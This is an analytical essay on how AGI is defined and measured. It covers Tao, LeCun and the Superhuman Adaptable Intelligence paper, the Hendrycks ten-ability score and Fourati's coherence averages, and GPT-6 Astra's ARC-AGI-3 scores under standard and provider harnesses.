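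Much of his prediction was right. By 2026, models could formalise research mathematics on an enormous scale, and the same models were excellent at programming. His prediction was also narrower than his title suggests. He argued for general-purpose reasoning "in all domains of mathematics and computer science", the fields where AI has advanced most.

However, Claude and OpenAI's models learned language from general text first and became strong at formal mathematics later, which is not the order Szegedy planned. They are therefore weaker evidence for his path than a formaliser that became general would have been. His method also needs a correct formal statement as its target. This is hard to supply outside the exact sciences, since axioms can't settle questions such as whether a eulogy is tactful.

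### What strong models do badly without a checker

AI research should suit these models well, since much of it is mathematics and code, and Wang considers it less difficult than the Riemann hypothesis. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested this by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar outcome when they repeated the work for one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol.

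The agents got constant feedback on their engineering, because a program either runs or crashes. They fell short when they had to judge whether a set of experiments answered an open question. Two case studies can't establish how common such failures are, and both models are older than the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof. But the case studies are evidence against the idea that a model able to solve famous mathematical problems only needs better supporting software to do research, because these agents already had working code.

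Writing has no checker at all. The journalist Kelsey Piper has been trying to get models to write good detective fiction. According to thezvi, she gives a model the lead-up to a scene in an obscure novel and asks it to predict what comes next, because models write worse when simply told to write. She still finds good prose very hard to get. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, however, thinks Google's Gemini Neon is great at writing. These are anecdotes about taste, but the disagreement illustrates why the skill is hard to train, since two informed readers would give different rewards.

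Even within mathematics, a system can be better at finding proofs than at explaining them. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on since about 2009. Her abstract for a talk on the proof, reprinted by Aaronson, says that OpenAI's write-up isn't especially readable to human mathematicians. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called Alpöge's release "garbled", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. If skill at finding proofs doesn't reliably bring skill at explaining them, it seems unlikely to bring skill at comforting patients or managing staff.

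### Tao's "artificial general cleverness"

In a December 2025 post, Terence Tao doubted that current tools were close to genuine AGI but thought that what he called "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. He meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might include brute-force computation or tricks that resemble something in the training data. These methods might often fail, but strict checking can filter out the failures, so the process is useful even if no single attempt is trustworthy. Tao added that cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people but much less so in AI tools.

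Tao grants that the system's cleverness is general, but he withholds the word "intelligence" because of how the system arrives at its answers. A definition based only on performance, like the DeepMind scale, cannot capture this distinction.

By September 2026, Tao had joined 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in a declaration about AI companies. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. The medallists accept that models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but object that companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark.

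The Riemann proof then challenged Tao's distinction. In March, as quoted by Understanding AI, he had said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October he thought a proof would take something beyond current AI. Current AI helped prove the hypothesis within weeks, so either the models have more than cleverness or the problem required less than he believed.

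Tao may have misjudged what the Riemann hypothesis required, as Hofstadter and Kasparov misjudged chess. Claude's most striking suggestion, a chain of √X theta lifts, repeats an operation on a huge scale. Readers may disagree about whether that is brute force or a brilliant idea. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, says that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in French in Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »*, 2026). Until mathematicians understand the proof, they will have trouble deciding how much new thinking it contains.

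Aaronson was less surprised than most. At dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he said not to be sure of such things anymore. In his title, he makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 description of language models as systems that only recombine the text they were trained on. The proof is strong evidence against that description, because nobody had written down a proof for Claude to repeat. It is weaker evidence against Tao's view, because he never claimed that the models only repeat things.

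A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved Aaronson's conjecture using an internal Claude model and the startup's own harness, the software that feeds a model tasks and passes on its actions. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much the harness contributed. He was awestruck by the proof, but also disappointed that people hadn't found one first. He thinks they very likely would have with some more years.

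The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He compares it to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that surprised experts. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, can think of nothing in the history of mathematics remotely comparable to the revolution of autumn 2026. These mathematicians are well placed to judge how hard the proof was, which supports Wang's claim about the height of the peak. But they have no special authority on whether medicine or business lies below it, and AlphaGo, the program in Yates's comparison, could only play Go.

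### LeCun's teenager

In a post that NDTV prints in full, LeCun makes one argument about performance and another about learning. He argues that superintelligence has not arrived because it should be able to do what ordinary people do, yet nobody has "level-5 autonomous driving" and no robot can match an untrained eight-year-old. He also points out that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, whereas car companies have billions of hours of data and still haven't fully automated driving.

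The argument from performance works only if general intelligence includes physical skill, which many current definitions leave out. Even under those definitions, Musk's claim would not follow, because he would still have to show that AI is far ahead of people in law, teaching, management and other fields.

Driving is also a weaker example than LeCun suggests. One user replied to him that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying customers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars without a human driver with human driving in the same areas. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is the company's own comparison, and its taxis operate only in areas it has prepared for.

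That restriction makes them level 4 on the industry's scale, while level 5 means driving anywhere and in any conditions a competent person could manage. The taxis therefore meet a standard of "better than people where they operate" but not LeCun's. A teenager after 20 hours wouldn't meet LeCun's standard either. California requires drivers under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice before getting a licence, and few parents would let a beginner drive in a snowstorm.

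LeCun's argument about learning is stronger. Another user objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, or about 100,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. But if the companies have even one billion hours of driving data, they have 10,000 times as much, and almost none of the teenager's hours were spent driving. The teenager learns quickly because running, cycling and watching traffic all help with driving, so the objection describes the kind of transfer that LeCun thinks machines lack.

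He has long held this view. According to Hindustan Times' *He’s Been Right About AI for 40 Years*, in 2025 he was already calling language models a dead end for surpassing human thought and planning a company to build "world models", which learn about their surroundings from visual information. Like Wang, whose business depends on language models having few limits, he has a commercial stake in the question.

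### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Nine months before the exchange with Musk, LeCun co-wrote a paper that goes further and rejects the idea of AGI altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence isn't general either. Evolution made people good at what kept them alive, and they don't notice the tasks they can't do. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He is poor at chess compared with a modern program, and looks good only because other humans are worse.

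The paper also cites Moravec's paradox, that chess is easier than walking for computers but harder for people. This is a direct objection to Wang's scale. People rank proving the Riemann hypothesis as harder than crossing a cluttered room because they evolved to cross rooms, and there is no reason to expect the same ranking to hold for a machine with a different history.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter defined as the ability to do well in every computable environment. Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

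The sliver is indeed tiny, even among rules that take ten yes-or-no facts and return one yes-or-no answer. Ten facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a rule can assign either answer to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules, a number with 309 digits. A person could learn only a minute fraction of them. But nearly all of these rules are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn, so failing to learn them is a poor reason to deny that people are general. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too lenient. With enough time and memory, an ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable, and most people wouldn't call it generally intelligent for that.

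Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, except that they object to the label "general" and to using human performance as the benchmark.

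They require any definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable, but their own is difficult to measure. They leave "useful" undefined, and a system may learn one kind of task quickly and another slowly, so somebody would still have to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the speeds. Measuring AGI requires a similar rule for combining results. The standard is also extremely broad for a paper that praises specialisation, since it covers everything people can do and more.

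In their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues predict that specialised systems will keep outperforming general ones. Training one system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same capacity, and they conclude that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. The mathematical results of 2026 are a problem for this view. AlphaProof was a specialised system, but general-purpose models produced many of the year's famous theorems. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that Anthropic may have trained its internal Claude heavily on mathematics, and that many large models send different inputs to different internal parts, which they count as specialisation. But if a general-purpose model counts as a specialist because of its internal parts, it is hard to see what result would count against their prediction.

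LeCun's November post is only partly consistent with the paper. He compares 20 hours with billions of hours, which measures speed of adaptation, as the paper recommends. But he also compares machines with a teenager, a child and a cat, while the paper rejects human performance as the natural reference point for AI. By the paper's standard, a fair test would give Claude a kind of work it has never encountered and measure how long it takes to surpass people.

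## GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored on ten human abilities

LeCun and his co-authors reject human performance as the benchmark for AI, but a few months before their paper, 33 researchers had based a test of AGI on human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The researchers divide that versatility into ten abilities and score AI systems from 0 to 100. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 57.

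The group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models. The two disagree about many other things.

### Abilities taken from psychology

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of three psychologists. Researchers in this tradition give many people a range of mental tests and look at which results rise and fall together. People with large vocabularies also tend to know more facts, so the theory places both under one broad ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the resulting hierarchy, which has the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted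 this approach in the past three decades.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out abilities such as smell, touch and bodily coordination, so an AGI by their definition doesn't have to be able to drive a car.

Each ability is worth ten points, which the researchers divide among narrower skills. A system usually earns a point by passing a test, with no credit for a near miss. The pass marks are fairly high. Most of the science and history points require the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of school, and full marks for pattern puzzles require scoring in the top tenth of people. A person would have to master every skill to score 100, and few well-educated adults would.

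### The results

| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | answering questions about a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | finding the rule behind a pattern, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
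| Working memory | reversing a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | describing images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, reacting and moving a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
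| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. To test storage, an evaluator shows the system something and checks in a new session whether it remembers. The system might have to answer questions about the plot of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experience, recall which name goes with which voice, or keep using a comma style that a user asked for a week earlier. GPT-5 can't do these things because it stops learning when its training ends, and it doesn't retain what it reads in one conversation for the next.

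Other zeros in the table are weaker evidence that an ability is missing. The tests are mostly pass or fail, so a system can have part of an ability and still score zero. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, although it had scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, which takes at least some reasoning.

If each of the ten abilities is a component of AGI, GPT-5 had two complete components: mathematics, and reading and writing. If the total score measures a degree of AGI, GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, take the second view and describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway. Adam Khoja is one of the 33 researchers, but he was not writing on their behalf.

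Earning half the points may not mean that half the work is done, because the last points may be much harder to earn than the first. Khoja and Hiscott therefore examine each gap separately, and they expect ordinary engineering to close most of them. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, compared with a human average of 88.9%. They think sound lags mainly because the large companies haven't made it a priority, given that a small startup had better voice models. The exception is memory storage, which they expect to need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

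Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Each of the ten abilities has a maximum score of 100%, so an average of 95% requires at least 50% in every ability, including memory storage. His forecast therefore depends on a breakthrough in memory storage. In a later note, he said the latest models had made him more confident.

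In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a later model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the figures from the original table. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra or the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof.

### What mathematics can add

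Mathematics is worth ten points, with one point for basic ability and one for proficiency in each of five branches. In arithmetic, the basic point is for calculating with numbers of up to five digits, and the proficiency point is for solving word problems about pens and salaries. The hardest material is competition problems for schoolchildren and calculus at about first- or second-year university level. GPT-4 earned four points, two of them for arithmetic, and GPT-5 earned all ten.

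GPT-5 received the maximum ten points for mathematics, so its total would still have been 57 if it had been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2025. The table has no separate column for narrow systems, like the one in "Levels of AGI", where superhuman mathematics could appear.

The ten-point limit prevents a very high score in one ability from making up for a lack of others. If GPT-5 far surpassed every mathematician and could earn 50 points for mathematics instead of ten, its total would rise to 97, and it would look almost like an AGI although it still couldn't remember anything from the day before. Because the definition requires a system to match a person in every ability, the score for each ability has to stop rising once the system has matched the person.

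A great proof might count towards other abilities, since Hendrycks and colleagues point out that advanced mathematics also requires on-the-spot reasoning. But GPT-5 already has full marks for deduction and planning. It lost its three reasoning points on patterns and on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning, and a proof would be little evidence of either ability. The card-sorting task is worth only one point out of 100, although this kind of adaptation would be close to central in definitions of AGI based on learning.

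### Whether strengths make up for gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten results, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the percentage scores. An alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The two means can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in mathematics, 60 in eight abilities, 0 in memory storage | 58 | 0 |
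| The same system with 1 in memory storage | 58.1 | 41.9 |
| 100 in mathematics, 20 in the other nine | 28 | 23.5 |
| 20 in all ten | 20 | 20 |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained in any ability makes up for a point lost in any other. The system that scores 60 in most abilities is therefore far ahead of the one that scores 20, and its missing memory lowers its mean by no more than six points compared with a memory score of 60. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but a single zero makes the mean zero, whatever the other scores are.

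The two bottom rows differ only in mathematics. Raising the mathematics score from 20 to 100 adds eight points to the arithmetic mean and 3.5 to the geometric mean, so a mathematical peak counts less than half as much in the geometric mean. Oddly, the geometric mean of the system with no memory jumps almost 42 points when its memory score rises from 0 to 1, a change its users might not notice.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90 but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing the whole ability profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. That comparison is a better argument for a scoring rule that penalizes weak abilities than for the average they chose.

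Human amnesia supports both sides. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, an American, could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He still scored above average on an IQ test, and it would be strange to give his general intelligence a score of zero. But he needed others to look after him for the rest of his life. If AGI means what an intelligence test measures in people, a machine with a severe memory gap may still qualify. Such a gap is much harder to reconcile with Gubrud's 1997 definition, which required a machine to be usable wherever a human mind would otherwise be needed.

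### Fourati's coherence measure

Fares Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, thinks a general intelligence needs "coherent sufficiency", meaning enough of every essential ability. He objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets excellence in one field hide a complete failure in another. Rather than choose one replacement, he uses a family of averages:

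M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten scores, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1.

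| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| Halfway to the geometric mean (p = 0.5) | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

Fourati used the same table of abilities, but his measure gives GPT-5 a quarter of the full AGI score rather than more than half. He would object to calling GPT-5 a quarter of the way to AGI, since he says nobody should describe a system with a severe gap in an essential ability as a given fraction of AGI. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the published total, but this doesn't affect his argument.

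GPT-5 scored zero in memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. The mean is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. He describes this floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no test in the set can detect a competence that small. With a floor of one thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31, and with one billionth it would be about 8. The coherence score is less sensitive to the floor because it also includes the milder rules, but it still depends partly on a number Fourati picked for convenience. The score also depends on his range of p, and both models would have scored higher if he had stopped at 0 instead of −1.

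As support, he points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and that these results are closer to GPT-5's score of 24 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. This is weak evidence, because the percentage on any puzzle set depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. Scores on an easier set would have been close to 58.

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 standard AI tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a coherence score of 67, only about five points below its arithmetic mean of about 72. None of the tests requires a model to remember anything between sessions, and Fourati acknowledges that a rule for combining scores can reveal only weaknesses that the tests measure.

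### Whether a theory about people fits machines

CHC describes how people differ from one another. Psychologists identified its abilities by looking for test results that vary together across a population, and this method can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same extent. Almost every adult could answer the repair shop question that the chatbots got wrong, so it wouldn't help psychologists measure differences between adults. CHC may therefore leave out abilities that people share but machines lack.

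The theory also justifies giving people short tests, but these may not work for machines, because a model may have practised on thousands of pattern puzzles and still reason badly on other problems.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say reasoning tests predict people's other abilities but may not predict an AI's, and they treat the pattern puzzles as a measure of abstract reasoning alone. They added common-sense questions to the knowledge tests and advise evaluators to reword questions in case a model has seen them in training. They also define each skill by the task, so a model that passes the suggested tests may still lack the skill.

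These replies are sensible, but they use CHC as little more than a checklist. The long record of evidence for CHC shows that the list covers the main ways human minds vary, but not that a machine with ten good scores would be generally intelligent. It also gives no reason to expect a machine's abilities to support one another as a person's do.

The checklist is still stricter than the loose comparisons people often make. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording is close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the claim fails their test because the "many" tasks could all come from abilities where models are strong.

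### The choice of abilities and weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability ten points because they wanted to favour breadth and didn't know which abilities matter most in a machine. They grant that other weights could be reasonable. If mathematics were worth half the total and the other nine shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 76. If memory storage were worth 30%, it would score 44. A mathematician and a personal assistant could each defend the weights that suit their work, and they would disagree about whether GPT-5 was closer to AGI or to a score of zero.

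The list of abilities also affects the weights. Three of the ten are kinds of memory, so memory counts for 30% and mathematics for 10%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory to measure the generality of AI but picks different abilities. It includes movement and the senses, and puts memory and speed in a separate measure of performance. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left out only memory storage, GPT-5's average would have been 63.

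How psychologists divide abilities affects the geometric mean even more than the arithmetic mean. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC and is one of the 33 researchers, has also published a list in which storing and retrieving long-term memories are one ability. GPT-5 scored 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval, so a combined ability would get 20%. The arithmetic mean of the nine abilities would then be 61, only four points above the original, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54.

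Splitting abilities has the reverse effect. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the five skills within it would be only 19%, because the model scored zero on the card-sorting task. Nearly everyone would score zero on something if abilities were divided finely enough. A deaf person would already score zero for hearing and therefore, under the geometric mean, for general intelligence. Any rule that penalizes gaps needs a separate argument about which abilities are essential, and CHC doesn't provide one.

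Publishing the profile avoids some of these problems. *GIM* (2026), a test of newer models in seven categories of thinking, found that models with similar totals had visibly different strengths. A company choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from the seven category scores than from the total. But a profile alone can't settle whether a system is an AGI, because somebody still has to decide how large a gap in its abilities is acceptable.

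### Notes, search engines and other tools

People write things down to remember them, so if a model can save notes and read them in its next session, it isn't obvious that it should still score zero for memory. Claude and Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, and a model that can reread its own files doesn't have to start over each day on a project that long.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to make up for a weakness. One is to put everything the model might need into its context window, the text it can consider at once. This works for a single project but becomes slow and expensive, and they argue it fails for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Another is to let a model search a database because it can't reliably recall facts. The model can then quote a document about a client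 without having learned from a year of working with that client. They would accept an added component that kept adjusting the model itself in response to experience.

The scoring rules are not quite consistent. The memory tests forbid external tools, but the current affairs test allows a search engine. This exception may be only practical, since a model that stopped learning last year can't know this year's news, but it lets a tool make up for the same weakness that the memory tests measure.

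In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers the related claim that models are already capable enough and lack only the right supporting software. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. He also argues that even if the claim were true, building that software is a large part of the problem, and AGI doesn't exist until somebody has built it.

His argument also implies that the software should count once it exists. An evaluator could score the model and its notes together, as long as the same combination took all ten parts of the test. A saved text file would make it easy to repeat yesterday's grocery list, but it would help less with recognising a voice or using a preference at the right moment, because the model would first have to detect that one of its notes was relevant. The combined system would also have to keep the notes itself, because if Alpöge had to remind Claude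 each morning where they had left off, he would be supplying some of the memory.

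## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the test of ten human abilities. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, and within four days executives at two companies had said AGI was here. Neither named a definition that Astra met or a result that would have proved them wrong.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He went further in an interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're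 there" (quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he promised 400,000 more processors at the same time, on a day when OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution. Earlier in the year, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. That standard requires a single success and no breadth. According to R&D World, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

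Others had announced that AGI had arrived well before Astra was released. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford did so in a 2023 essay, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen said OpenAI's o3 was AGI.

Brockman had given a more usable definition some months before the launch. He told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", which R&D World presents as his view of how close AGI was. He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought its abilities would still be uneven, but that it would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This is a weakest-field rule restricted to computer work. An AI could be superhuman at mathematics under this rule, but that would not bring it closer to AGI, so the relevant figures are Astra's results on ordinary computer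 tasks. Brockman stressed such tasks at the launch, saying Astra could "zip through spreadsheets", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But he also emphasized its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on a different definition.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet set out that definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, so what a system can already do is poor evidence of how intelligent it is. Without its refinements, his formula for one task is roughly

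efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has encountered before. Prior knowledge is what its designers or evolution built in. Experience is everything it has practised on, including its training data. A system's intelligence is its average efficiency over a chosen range of tasks.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a card game that is equally new to both. Each starts with prior knowledge worth ten games of practice, but one then needs 50 games and the other needs 5 million. Counting prior knowledge and practice together, the first used 60 games and the second 5,000,010, so the first is about 83,000 times as efficient even though their skill is identical.

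With enough data, a developer can raise a system's skill to almost any level without making it better at learning. The formula accounts for this because extra data increases the denominator and also makes the task less novel, which lowers the difficulty in the numerator. Deep Blue scores poorly because its 8,000 chess patterns were prior knowledge, and AlphaZero scores poorly because it played millions of games against itself. For the same reason, proving a famous theorem doesn't show whether a model learns efficiently.

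The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, turns this into a standard for AGI. The foundation writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a system qualifies if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so that neither people nor models have a head start. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and people solved every game.

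The score depends on the number of actions. On each level it is

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%, which makes trying everything a hopeless strategy. An AI that needs only five still gets 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* adds that later levels count for more, and that only actions that change the game are counted, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

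The test therefore measures experience inside the game but not computing power. It also can't measure a model's earlier training, which is by far the largest part of its experience. ARC Prize deals with this indirectly, by making the games so unfamiliar that earlier training should help little.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. GPT-5.5 later reached 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although OpenAI says the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wondered how a model that works on Erdős problems could fail at more than nine in ten games that ordinary people can beat. The model looked like the clearest example yet of mathematical skill without the ability to learn something new.

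Part of the answer turned out to lie in the test's software.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's official harness, the software around the model, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so at each turn the model had to work out again what it had been doing. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company switched on two features of its own software. One kept the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (From 7.8% that would be nearly a fivefold rise, not a threefold one, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.)

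ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. In its Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's two features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
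| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. These figures suggest that Astra could work out the games well enough, and that its main trouble in the Standard harness was losing track of its earlier thinking.

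The adapter's fairness depends on what it supplies. When a person writes a harness for particular games, the model's score can partly reflect that person's understanding. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet rules out harnesses like that but accepts general settings that a company did not develop for the test and that all its customers can use. OpenAI says its two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

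People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that takes this memory away from a model gives it a handicap that no human player had. That makes 99.9% the better measure of what Astra can do, while 62.7% is better for ranking it against other companies' models. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and by that standard Astra still falls short. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which appear side by side in OpenAI's launch table, is unfair on any view because the two scores come from different harnesses.

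In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This baseline is the median player who finished the level. When the test launched, The Decoder described a stricter one, the second-best of ten first-time players. Even so, Chollet's group had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people, and Astra's results proved this wrong.

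### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that the model is an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop considers invention the largest remaining gap, and that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it.

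The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it hadn't changed its standard in response to Astra's score, even if introducing a new test each time a system beats the old one looks that way. The tests have always been better at showing that a system lacks an ability people have than at showing that it has AGI. Untrained people can solve these games, so a system that can't is missing something people have, but one that can may still be missing other things.

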